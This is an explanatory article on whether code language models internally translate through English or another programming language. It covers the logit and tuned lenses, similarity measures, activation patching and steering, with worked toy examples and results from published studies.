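# Do code language models think in another language before they write code?

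## What would it mean for a code model to think in another language?

A code language model is a neural network that writes computer programs. It computes a probability for every fragment that could come next in a given text, such as a request in English or the first half of a file. Ordinary software then picks one fragment, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train these models mostly on English and on source code in a few popular programming languages, yet the models also write Rust, OCaml and Lua. When they do, the network might work out the problem in a language that is common in its training data and convert the result only at the end.

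The question came to code from research on human languages. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked in *Do Llamas Work in English?* whether Meta's Llama-2 models use English as an intermediate step when processing French or Chinese text. They found English words when they decoded the network's middle layers as if they were the last. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* whether English or some programming language serves as that step when a model writes code.

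Between input and output, a code model computes a series of vectors. Here, thinking in another language means that some of these vectors represent words or code in a language other than the one the model is about to write, and that the output depends on those representations.

### One line of Rust

A Rust loop over the numbers 0 to 9 begins `for i in 0..10`. The two dots define a range that includes its left end but not its right. Suppose the text stops after `for i in 0` and the model has to supply the dots.

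A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It might split this line into `for`, `i`, `in` and `0`, though the splits differ from model to model. They follow the statistics of the text the tokenizer learned from, and often don't match the grammar of the programming language. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of `.factorial`, which becomes `.factor` and `ial`. With a space after the dot, the same code becomes a dot and a whole `factorial`. A compiler treats the two versions as identical, but the language model in the example mistranslated the first and translated the second correctly. Splits like this also complicate any search for "the word" inside a network, since a programming concept may have no single token.

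Next the network looks up a vector for each token. In Llama-2 7B, the smallest model that Wendler and colleagues studied, the vector has 4,096 numbers. It then passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it:

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the vector at token position $i$ after layer $j$. In $f_j$, attention gathers information from this position and earlier ones, and then a feed-forward network processes the result. The zero in our line starts from the same vector as the zero in `x = 0;`, and nothing in that vector indicates a range. Attention adds information from `for` and `in`, and the hidden state at the zero changes layer by layer until the dots are a good guess for the next token.

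The last step turns the hidden state into a prediction. After a final normalisation, which rescales the vector, the network multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z = U h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Each score $z_t$ is the dot product of the hidden state with one token's row, so it is high when the two vectors point the same way. The second formula, the softmax, converts scores to probabilities. If `..` scores two points higher than `..=` (Rust's notation for a range that includes its right end), then `..` is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

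Llama-2's matrix has 32,000 rows. More recent code models have the same general structure but different dimensions. For example, Mellum 2, from the toolmaker JetBrains, has 28 layers, hidden states of 2,304 numbers and a vocabulary of 98,304 tokens (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026, *Mellum2 Technical Report*).

In normal use, a model multiplies only the hidden state after the last layer by the unembedding matrix $U$. Standard training scores the final prediction and does not require the middle layers to resemble words. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also multiply an earlier one by $U$ and see which tokens score highest, a technique called the logit lens. Kargaran and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama 7B, a code model from Meta, as it translated a Java loop into Rust. The intermediate layers decoded to words such as `interval`, `range` and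 `until`, none of which is a keyword in Java or Rust.

### What the models learn from

The training data can explain why English would turn up there. Mellum 2 was trained on 10.65 trillion tokens in three phases. Web text and general knowledge made up 70% of the first phase and code 23%; by the last phase, code had reached 59%. Over the whole run, roughly a third of the tokens were code and more than half were web text. The code portion also contains summaries, commit messages and task descriptions in natural language, along with translations from one programming language to another. The model is therefore trained directly on turning English into code and on translating between programming languages, which makes an internal translation step at least conceivable.

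CodeLlama arrived at a similar mixture in a different way. Meta took the finished weights of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English, and trained them on another 500 billion tokens of mostly code. IBM went further with its Granite code model and removed the non-English data, according to *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026).

Source code is partly English. The designers of early programming languages chose English keywords, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, requires posts to be in English. Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu (2026), in *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here*, sampled 62,500 GitHub repositories and found that the non-English share of comments rose from 3.6% in 2015 to 11.9% in 2025, but identifiers, the names programmers give to variables and functions, stayed mostly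 English. A Korean programmer's Java file may have Korean comments around a method called `getUser`.

The imbalance among programming languages follows a different pattern. Code datasets are built from public code, so they reflect the habits of the people who wrote it. *UltraData-Code* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with about 192 million GitHub repositories and ended with 3.98 billion files after screening, cleaning and removing near-duplicates. The survey *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes public code and tutorials as heavily skewed toward a few languages. The skew is visible in Stack-Edu, a widely used public collection of code selected for its educational value. *SWHForest* (2026) samples 52.1 million files from Stack-Edu's ten largest languages, of which 17.43 million are Java, 9.48 million Python and 0.45 million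 Rust. *TokEval* (2026) measures seven Stack-Edu languages by size instead. Of about 50 GB, JavaScript has the most at 12.7 GB, followed by Java and Python at 11.0 GB each, while Rust has 1.3 GB.

Rust is scarce by either count, but no programming language has anything like the nine-tenths share that English has in Llama 2's text, which matters for any claim that models favour one. TypeScript has the most contributors on GitHub in 2026, followed by Python and JavaScript, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese trade-press account of GitHub's annual survey. In the same survey, AI agents choose TypeScript most often when nobody specifies a language. Yet *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model tested defaults to Python. A "favoured" language could mean the one most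 frequent in training or the one most frequent in the output, and these may differ.

### Four accounts of the middle layers

Perhaps the network translates through English. The hidden state in the middle layers would represent an English word, such as `until`, and the later layers would convert that word into its Rust equivalent. English would then be a pivot language in the strict sense, one that content passes through on its way from input to output. A strict pivot could lose information that the code needs. The English phrase "from 0 to 10" doesn't specify whether the range includes 10, but in Rust `0..10` stops at 9 and `0..=10` includes 10. If only the English phrase reached the later layers, they would lack the information to select the right range.

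The pivot could also be a programming language. The hidden state would stand for Python's `range(0, 10)`, and later layers would rewrite that as Rust. This would lose less information, since Python's `range` also excludes its upper bound. But Python has no notation for some things Rust expresses, such as which part of a program owns a piece of memory. The network would have to add that information after the pivot or carry it around the pivot by another path.

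Wendler and colleagues settled on a third account for Llama-2, in which the middle layers work in a concept space, a region of hidden states that encodes meaning shared across languages and happens to lie nearer to English tokens than to others. On this account, the hidden state for "range that stops before its end" has larger dot products with the unembedding matrix's rows for English words than with its row for the two dots. Decoding the state early therefore ranks English words highest, but no later layer has to process them as words. Wendler and colleagues still accept calling English a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

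The fourth account drops the reference to English. The network holds the algorithm in no language and represents the output language separately. Christensen and colleagues write this as a sum:

$$Z(f, \lambda, s) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda) + Z_S(s)$$

$Z$ is the internal state once the model has processed a programming task. In their experiments it covers the vectors that a model stores for a stretch of the prompt, rather than a single hidden state. The function $f$ is what the program computes, $\lambda$ is the programming language, $s$ is the strategy (a loop or recursion, say), and $Z_0$ is whatever all tasks have in common. The substance of the claim is that each term depends mainly on its own variable. Take two tasks that differ only in their function, and the other terms cancel:

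$$Z(f^*, \lambda, s) - Z(f, \lambda, s) \approx Z_F(f^*) - Z_F(f)$$

The language no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the difference between "sum the digits" and "multiply the digits", measured in Java, should also turn a digit-summing program into a digit-multiplying one in Rust. The claim does not require the sum to hold at every layer.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the choice: early decoding, the similarity between hidden states, and interventions, in which a researcher changes a hidden state and watches the output.

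| Account | Early decoding of the middle layers | Similarity between hidden states | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation through English | English words for the coming code, whatever the output language | Code in any language lies close to its English description | A different English word in the middle yields different code; without the word, the code fails |
| Translation through a favoured programming language | Keywords of that language, including ones that others lack | Every other language lies closer to the favoured one than to the rest | A change to the favoured language's version carries over to the output; damage to that language harms all the others |
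| Concept space nearer to English | English words, as a by-product | The same program gives similar states in different languages | A different concept changes the output in any language; removal of the English word alone does little |
| Algorithm in no language | No language in particular, perhaps no readable words | The same program matches across languages after subtraction of the language part | An edit to the algorithm from one language works in another; an edit to the language leaves the algorithm intact |

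Translation through English and an English-leaning concept space both predict English words in the middle layers, so even a clear early-decoding result cannot distinguish between them. Many code tokens are also hard to assign to a single language. The token `range` is an English word, a built-in name in Python and a keyword in Go. Kargaran and colleagues note that many programming languages share `if`, `for`, `while` and `return`, because newer languages borrow from older ones. Finding `while` in layer 20 is therefore very weak evidence of which language it belongs to. Python's `elif` would be better evidence of a Python pivot, since it is not an English word and Rust has no such keyword.

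Similarity between hidden states can also be misleading. Researchers usually measure it by the cosine of the angle between two states, but hidden states tend to point in similar directions whatever the input, a property known as anisotropy. A high cosine between the states for a Java program and its Rust version is therefore informative only if unrelated programs have lower cosines.

Interventions are the best test of whether a model thinks in another language, because only they test whether the later layers use what the middle layers contain. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another, while steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. A failed intervention proves less than a successful one, because an edit can cause broken code just by pushing the hidden states to values they never normally take.

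The last two accounts can both be true of one model. A concept space can lie near English and still represent the algorithm separately from the output language. Translation through English and translation through Python are harder to combine for the same token, though a network could use one for loops and the other for error messages.

### Detours on paper

All four accounts concern hidden states, which a user never sees, but models also take detours through another language in visible text. In the ordinary loop, which *Tyler* (2026) sets out in formulas, the model samples a token, and the vector for that token joins the input for the next step. A model that writes "loop from 0 up to but not including 10" before writing the Rust has gone through English in text the user can read. *Tyler* belongs to a family of systems that feed vectors back in place of some of the tokens. These systems can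 spread a detour over many steps without writing any of it out, so whether a detour is visible depends on whether it produces text, not on how many steps it takes.

Having models write out an intermediate step in another language has helped before. Wendler and colleagues cite work in which models answered non-English questions better after translating them into English, which was part of the reason for asking whether models do the same thing internally without being prompted. For code, the survey by Jiang and colleagues describes methods that closely resemble the accounts above. NL in the Middle has the model describe the source program in natural language before writing the target program. InterTrans translates from source to target through other familiar programming languages. PseudoEval has the model work from pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that isn't tied to a particular programming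 language. If a method like InterTrans raises scores, that shows that having Python in the prompt helps the model, but not whether the model builds anything like Python in its middle layers when nobody asks for it.

Some coding agents visibly detour through Python when asked to write Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language with eight one-character commands, whose programs move a pointer along a row of memory cells. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on 80 short problems in each of four unusual languages, including Brainfuck. Each agent was a language model that could edit files, run programs, and submit each solution up to three times against six hidden tests. The instructions didn't suggest a method. On Brainfuck, the two strongest agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and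 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, often stopped writing the language by hand and instead wrote Python programs that printed it.

On one early problem, Opus submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck, and the 24,500-byte output passed every test. In Python, a memory cell can have a name and arithmetic can become a reusable function, whereas in handwritten Brainfuck the writer has to keep track of all of that. When the researchers forbade generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 problems. With generators, it solved 79 in Python, 77 in JavaScript and 79 in Rust. Opus solved 27 without generators, and with them it solved 64 in Python, 63 in JavaScript and 55 in Rust.

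The model wrote the Python to a file as output, token by token, and the Python interpreter, an ordinary program outside the network, converted it into Brainfuck. This example therefore doesn't show a model thinking in Python and translating into Brainfuck. A further experiment shows how much the Python code contributed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems both unaided and with written advice to use generators, but it solved 64 with a library of ready-made helper code for building them.

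Sharma and colleagues logged commands, files and test results but not hidden states, so their results fit any of the four accounts. The forward pass behind each token of a generator may have gone through English, another programming language, or neither. GPT-5.4's nearly equal scores with three generator languages are not evidence against a favoured internal language, since a model that derived every line of Rust from an internal Python version could still write a good generator in Rust. Failing 51 of 80 problems when it had to write Brainfuck directly is not evidence against internal translation from Python either, because it is hard to write thousands of pointer movements without a mistake, whatever the middle layers contain.

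## How is a hidden state read as words, and how is the reading tested?

A researcher needs a model's weights to read its hidden states as words. Meta published the weights of Llama-2 and CodeLlama, but outsiders cannot examine GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 this way. The reading itself takes one normalisation and one matrix multiplication. Deciding which language the resulting tokens belong to is harder, and finding out whether the network uses them is harder still.

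### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, using OpenAI's GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the tokens decoded from GPT-2's successive layers converged fairly steadily on the final prediction.

Take `for i in 0` again. The researcher runs the model once on this text and saves the hidden state at the zero after each of the 32 layers. Each saved state then goes through the same final steps as the one from the last layer:

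$$P^{(j)}(t) = \operatorname{softmax}\left(U\,\operatorname{Norm}(h^{(j)})\right)_t$$

This gives 32 ranked lists of candidates for the next token, one per layer. The last list is the model's actual prediction.

Since each layer adds to the hidden state, the state after the last layer $L$ is the state after layer $j$ plus everything the later layers contributed:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{L} f_k$$

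The logit lens leaves out the sum of what the layers after $j$ add, so it shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing, which never happens in normal use.

A toy model with three numbers per hidden state, no normalisation and a vocabulary of two tokens shows the arithmetic. The unembedding vector of `until` is (2, 0, 0) and that of `..` is (0, 2, 0). A middle layer produces the state (1.5, 0.5, 5). The score of `until` is 2 × 1.5 = 3 and the score of `..` is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A late layer produces (0.5, 2, 0), which gives scores of 1 and 4 and probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. The most probable token therefore changes from an English word in the middle layer to Rust syntax in the late layer.

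The third coordinate is the largest number in the middle state, but it doesn't affect the reading because both unembedding vectors have a zero there. If the 5 were −5, `until` would still get 0.88. Later layers can still use that coordinate, however. It might encode that the range stops before its end, and later layers might produce the two dots from it alone. The lens would then have read `until` correctly from the first coordinate, which plays no role in the output.

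Real models rarely have a direction that is completely invisible to the lens. Wendler and colleagues found that the rows of Llama-2's unembedding matrix span the whole space but are spread through it unevenly, and they measured how far hidden states overlap with the rows, a quantity they call token energy. Normalisation also affects the reading. If the toy model divided its middle state by its root-mean-square size, about 3.03, the probability of `until` would drop from 0.88 to 0.66. The third coordinate contributes to that size, so it would weaken the reading even though the lens can't show what the coordinate represents.

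### The tuned lens

The lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top decoded token in more than half the layers was often the input token. They also found that the lens was biased in GPT-Neo 2.7B. Averaged over a large sample of text, it consistently gave some tokens more probability than the final layer did. The mismatch was 4 or 5 bits in most layers, while the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

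A biased lens favours some words for every input, so their appearance is not evidence about any particular input. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found this problem in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* when they tested whether Llama-3's middle layers decode to the role that an upcoming name will play in a sentence, such as "agent" or "recipient". The word "agent" almost always scored highest, whatever the role. The correct role scored highest only after they subtracted each word's average probability.

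Part of the trouble is that a network may store the same information in different directions at different layers. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues corrects for this with a trained map at each layer:

$$\operatorname{TunedLens}_j(h) = \operatorname{LogitLens}(A_j h + b_j)$$

For Llama-2 7B, each matrix $A_j$ would have 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$ so that the decoded probabilities match those of the final layer as closely as possible. The trained lens had much less bias and predicted the model's output far better.

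A map trained to match the model's final prediction is the wrong tool for studying latent languages, because it can hide the word that a middle layer favors. Suppose the toy model's final prediction is `..` and a researcher trains a map on its middle layer. The map could learn to add 0.4 times the third coordinate to the second, which turns (1.5, 0.5, 5) into (1.5, 2.5, 5). The scores become 3 for `until` and 5 for `..`, so `..` now has the 0.88 probability that `until` had before. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training would "optimize away" the detour they were looking for, and Kargaran and colleagues made the same choice when they studied code.

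The tuned reading isn't false, though, because the third coordinate did contain enough to predict the dots. The tuned lens shows which final token a simple map can predict from a state, whereas the logit lens shows which tokens the state already resembles. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied both lenses to the same hidden states of several multilingual models. The logit lens put more probability on English, and the tuned lens put more on the languages of the task, much as Wendler and colleagues had feared. The comparison didn't include code, and nobody has an independent record of a model's latent language to check either reading against.

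### From tokens to languages

The researcher still has to assign the decoded tokens to languages. Studies do this in different ways, which can give different results for the same reading. Suppose the lens gives `until` a probability of 0.5, `for` 0.3 and `..` 0.2, and the candidate languages are English and Rust.

| Method | English | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pair, `until` against `..` | 0.50 | 0.20 |
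| Keyword lists | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Bayes' rule, with invented token frequencies | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With matched pairs, the researcher chooses one correct answer per language in advance and measures only the probabilities of those answers. Wendler and colleagues used this method because many tokens belong to several languages. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. One of their prompts lists four French words with Chinese translations and then a fifth French word without one. They used single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations, so each language's probability was the probability of one token.

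Few languages allow that. Only 13% of the Russian words in their repetition and fill-in-the-blank tasks were single tokens. For longer words, they added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word, which for "flower" includes `f`, `fl` and `flow`. But `f` can also begin "function", so some of that probability may belong to other words. They dropped word pairs that start alike, such as "photograph" and the French "photographier". *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) improved the method by counting synonyms from a multilingual dictionary, since "shop" in French can be "magasin", "boutique" or "commerce".

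Code is hard to pair with English words. The English counterpart of `..` could be "until", "to" or "through", and if a test counted only "until", a model that put its probability on "to" would appear to use English less than it does. Similarly, Wu and colleagues could rarely find an English phrase and a piece of Python code with the same meaning.

Keyword lists don't require a known answer, so they work on whole programs. Kargaran and colleagues collected the keywords and built-in names of 22 programming languages, took English words from a dictionary database called PanLex, and kept only entries that are single tokens. At each position and layer, they compared the ten most probable decoded tokens with the lists. A token like `for` counts toward English, Rust and most other programming languages, which is why the second row of the table adds up to more than 1. To limit the confusion, they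 reported English words that are also keywords separately from those that aren't. The dots count toward no language because the lists contain words, and the same is true of the variable names, numbers and punctuation that make up much of any program.

The keyword lists also differ in length. If a lens returned tokens at random, a language with 100 listed keywords would get twice as many hits as one with 50. C++ and C# have some of the longest lists in the study, so without a correction for length, their high scores among the individual programming languages are weak evidence that the model favours them.

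Wu and colleagues used token frequencies instead, in their work on natural languages. They counted how often each token $w$ occurs in web text in each language $z$. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies around, from how common a token is in a language to how probable a language is given the token. If all languages are equally likely to begin with, it reads:

$$P(z \mid w) = \frac{P(w \mid z)}{\sum_{z'} P(w \mid z')}$$

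Each decoded token's probability under the lens is then divided among the languages in these proportions. The table assumes that `until` is four times as frequent in English text as in Rust files, that `for` is equally frequent in both, and that `..` occurs only in Rust. English gets 0.5 × 0.8 from `until` and 0.3 × 0.5 from `for`, or 0.55 in total.

This avoids double counting, and a long keyword list no longer raises a language's score. But it splits `for` evenly whether the model is about to write a loop or a preposition. If the researcher adds Python as a candidate and `for` is equally frequent in it, English's share of that token drops from a half to a third, although the hidden state has not changed. Rust files also contain English comments and identifiers, so even an ordinary English word counts partly as Rust. A word fragment such as `ial`, the second half of the split `.factorial`,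 is credited to whichever languages use it most.

### Probability and rank

Kargaran and colleagues report keyword probabilities and the reciprocal rank of the highest-ranked keyword, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. A keyword can rank high in a layer even when its probability is low. If a model spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens, each would get about 0.00003, so in an early layer a token can rank first with a probability of 0.001. In the first half of the layers, English words appeared among the top-ranked tokens, but their probabilities stayed close to zero.

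A word can have a high reciprocal rank even if the model would almost never write it. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95 in the last layer and `while` is second with 0.02, the reciprocal rank of `while` is 0.5. Kargaran and colleagues found averages of about 0.4 in that layer for both English words and programming keywords, but the model could still have been nearly certain of a different token. A long list of words also has an advantage, because only its highest-ranked word counts.

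Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, supplemented ranks with a direct comparison. They gave CodeLlama 7B lines of Python that lacked their closing parentheses. Where two were missing, the correct token was `))`, which the tokenizer treats as a single unit. In the median case it entered the top ten at layer 18 and reached first place at layer 25. They also subtracted the score of a particular wrong answer, a single `)`, from the score of the right one. The difference depends only on the two tokens compared:

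$$z_a - z_b = \ln \frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

In the toy model, `until` scores 2 higher than `..` in the middle layer and 3 lower in the late layer. A question about two languages is often a comparison of two such scores, and the scores of the other 31,998 tokens don't affect the difference between them.

### Similarity between hidden states

Researchers can also compare hidden states without decoding them, usually by cosine similarity:

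$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite ways. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. A loop gives (10, 1) in Java and (10, 2) in Rust, and a sorting routine gives (10, −1) in Java and (10, −2) in Rust. The two loops have a cosine of 0.995, but this is weak evidence of a shared representation, because the Java loop and the Rust sorting routine are unrelated and still have a cosine of 0.956. Both cosines are high because all four states share the large first number. After subtracting the average of the four states, (10, 0), the cosine is 1 for the two loops and −1 for the unrelated pair.

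Anisotropy of this kind is severe in real models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) measured the cosine between random pairs of hidden states in 21 text models. In the layers where languages seemed to share most, the average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across models. A cosine of 0.95 between a Java program and its Rust translation would be unremarkable in most of them. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract the average similarity of non-matching pairs in each layer. Kargaran and colleagues instead use MEXA, which counts how often a program is closer to its own translation than to any other program.

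Subtracting an average does not remove every distortion. In some of the models that Holmström and colleagues tested, two directions accounted for 98% of the variation among hidden states. A classifier that had to identify which of ten languages a text was in did no better than chance using those two directions, but was 96 to 99% accurate using all the others. Anyone relying on a similarity measure dominated by the two large directions would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped distinguishing between languages, because the differences are in the other directions.

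Translations may also look alike on the surface. The parallel programs in Kargaran and colleagues' collection use the same variable names, and mostly the same comments, in every language. Wu and colleagues controlled for a similar overlap when they compared English sentences with formal descriptions of their meaning. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", they made a second description with the same words but the women's roles swapped. In most models, the hidden state for the sentence was closer to the correct description than to the swapped one. An equivalent control for code would keep the variable names and change the algorithm.

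### Activation patching

To test whether later layers use what a lens reading or a cosine describes, activation patching overwrites a hidden state in a run on a target prompt $T$ with one from a run on a source prompt $S$:

$$h_i^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{i'}^{(j)}(S)$$

*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with two prompts about landmarks. The model completes the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", with "Paris", and the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on each prompt, then runs the target prompt again, replacing the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the source. If the output changes to "Paris", the copied state was enough to cause that answer in the target's context.

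The difference between the prompts determines what the test isolates. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that changing the Colosseum to the Louvre traces the landmark, while changing the sentence from English to Italian traces the language. For the Rust line, a comment above the loop could ask for the numbers "up to 10" in the source prompt and "below 10" in the target, so that the source calls for `..=` and the target for `..`. A patch that changed the target's output from `..` to `..=` would locate the information about the end of the range, but would not show whether the network held that information as an English phrase.

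Patching a hidden state from a prompt that works into one that doesn't tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the right answer. Patching in the other direction tests whether the original state is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that one result does not imply the other, because networks have backup components. If a model can produce `..` through either an English word or Python's `range`, damaging the English route may leave the output intact even though the model normally uses it. In one case they cite, backup components made up for about 70% of the effect of a component that researchers had disabled.

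The useful observation is the layer at which the patch begins to work. Success after the last layer is uninformative. If the researcher copies the complete state at the last position there, the model always outputs the source's answer, because only the unembedding matrix comes after it.

Dumas and colleagues used this to separate a word's meaning from the language the model will write it in. Their source prompt asked Llama-2 7B to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and their target prompt asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it at layer 11 or earlier, the model still wrote "lemon" in Chinese. At layers 12 to 16 it wrote "limone", the target's concept in the source's output language, and at later layers it wrote "libro", the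 answer to the source prompt.

This pattern could mean that the model stores the concept and the language separately, but Dumas and colleagues noted that it would also appear if the model first settled on Italian and then represented "book" in a form tied to a particular pair of languages. To distinguish the two explanations, they averaged the states for one concept over prompts in several languages and patched in the average. If the representations were language-specific and incompatible, the mixture should be useless to the later layers. Translation improved, which favours separate storage.

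### Steering

Patching replaces everything in a state, whereas steering only adds a vector $v$, with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The vector is usually the difference between two others, one for what the researcher wants to strengthen and one for what they want to weaken. These may be the hidden states for two contrasting prompts or two rows of the unembedding matrix.

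A steering vector made from rows of the unembedding matrix can change the final scores directly, without any later layer processing it. In the toy model, the row for `until` minus the row for `..` is (2, −2, 0). Adding half of this to the late state (0.5, 2, 0) gives (1.5, 1, 0), which raises the probability of `until` from 0.05 to 0.73. Wu and colleagues saw this risk in steering Spanish text with "Good" minus "Bad". That difference may be nearly parallel to "Bueno" minus "Malo", in which case the English vector would raise the Spanish word's score by itself. For their multilingual tests, they took the vector from hidden states instead.

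This objection applies less to their Python experiment. Python's `range` accepts either an end alone, as in `range(10)`, or a start and an end, as in `range(0, 10)`. For 159 calls of the short form, Wu and colleagues added the unembedding vector of "start" minus that of "end" to Llama-2's hidden state at the opening parenthesis, after layer 17. At the most effective strength, this changed 67% of the calls to the longer form with `0` as the start. The model wrote `0`, not the word "start", and there is little reason to think that the vector favours `0` directly, so the later layers must have converted "start" into `0`.

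This result shows that a direction taken from English words can control Python output. It doesn't show that Llama-2 relies on that direction when nobody adds it, and it holds only for calls like the ones tested. The result also fits two explanations, that the model translates through English or that it works in a concept space near English. If the concept of a starting value lies close to the word "start" in that space, a vector built from the word will move the concept too.

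To separate these accounts, a researcher would have to remove only the English part of a state. In the toy model, that means setting the first coordinate of (1.5, 0.5, 5) to zero and keeping the 5. If the later layers still write `..`, they didn't need `until`. If they fail, the English word may have been necessary, or the edit may have removed part of a concept that happened to point in the same direction.

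## Do multilingual text models pass through English?

When Llama-2 is about to write a Chinese word, its middle layers usually decode to the English word with the same meaning. Wendler and colleagues reported this in 2024 based on three simple tasks. Later studies found the pattern in longer texts too, but also found models whose middle layers favour Chinese or Japanese.

### Three tasks with one right answer

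Only 0.13% of Llama-2's training text was Chinese, but that was still about 2.6 billion tokens out of two trillion. Wendler and colleagues tested the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers.

The matched pairs were 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, and their English translations. The translation task uses the word-list prompt described in the previous section, which might end with the French "fleur" ("flower"). The repetition task has the same layout with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy the word. In the cloze task, the model fills in a blank in a Chinese sentence, such as one describing a ball as something used in soccer and basketball.

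In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word's grew slowly before rising sharply in the last five layers. This happened at all three model sizes on both translation and cloze tasks. When the model translated from French to Chinese, for example, the middle layers decoded to the English word "flower", even though the task involved only French and Chinese. The French word had essentially no probability at any layer, so the lens was not just detecting the input.

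The results were similar when the output was German, French or Russian, and when the model was Mistral-7B, which comes from a different developer.

### Token energy

The 70B model passed through three phases as it translated into Chinese:

| Layers | Entropy of the decoded tokens | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
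| 71–80 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the lens spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_t P(t)\log_2 P(t)$$

Entropy would be about 15 bits if probability were spread evenly over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, and 1 bit if it were split evenly between two. The lens's predictions are therefore close to random in the first 40 layers. From layer 41, they are confident and in English.

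Literal translation would explain this. The model would work out "flower" by the middle layers and convert it to Chinese after layer 70. Wendler and colleagues doubted that explanation because so little of the hidden state pointed toward any token at all. They measured this with token energy, which compares the state $h$ with the rows $u_t$ of the unembedding matrix:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\operatorname{mean}_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

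The numerator is the average squared cosine between the state and the rows. The denominator is the average squared cosine among the rows themselves, which corrects for their uneven spread. An energy of 1 means the state lines up with the tokens as well as a typical token does, while an energy of 0 means it is at right angles to every row, so the lens would give all tokens the same score.

In the toy model from the previous section, the rows were (2, 0, 0) for `until` and (0, 2, 0) for `..`. The middle state (1.5, 0.5, 5) has an average squared cosine of 0.045 with these rows. The average squared cosine among the rows themselves is 0.5, since each row has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. Dividing 0.045 by 0.5 gives a squared energy of 0.09, so the energy is 0.30. The late state (0.5, 2, 0) has a third coordinate of zero, so its energy is 1. Yet the lens gave confident readings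 of both states, with probabilities of 0.88 for the middle state and 0.95 for the late one.

The real model can also combine low energy with a confident reading, because its hidden states are long. After normalisation, a state in the 70B model has a length of about 90, and a row of the unembedding matrix has an average length of 1.52. A token whose row has a cosine of only 0.1 with the state therefore scores about 13.7 higher than a token whose row is at right angles to the state. The softmax makes the first token roughly 900,000 times as probable as the second, although the first token's direction accounts for only 1% of the state's squared length.

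Token energy stayed near 20% throughout the English phase and rose only when Chinese replaced English. If the model had first produced an English word the way it produces an output word, the energy should have risen for English too. Wendler and colleagues therefore proposed their concept space, and they attribute its closeness to English to the amount of English in Llama-2's training. The middle states also carry context and information about the target language. In the last layers, the model discards information that isn't needed for the next token, and the energy rises.

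This makes literal translation less likely but doesn't exclude it. Token energy measures how much of a state lies near the token directions, not which part of the state the later layers use. In the toy model, the later layers could read only the first coordinate, which stands for `until`, and ignore the 5. The model would then be translating through English, but the energy of the middle state would still be 0.30. Only interventions can show which part the later layers use.

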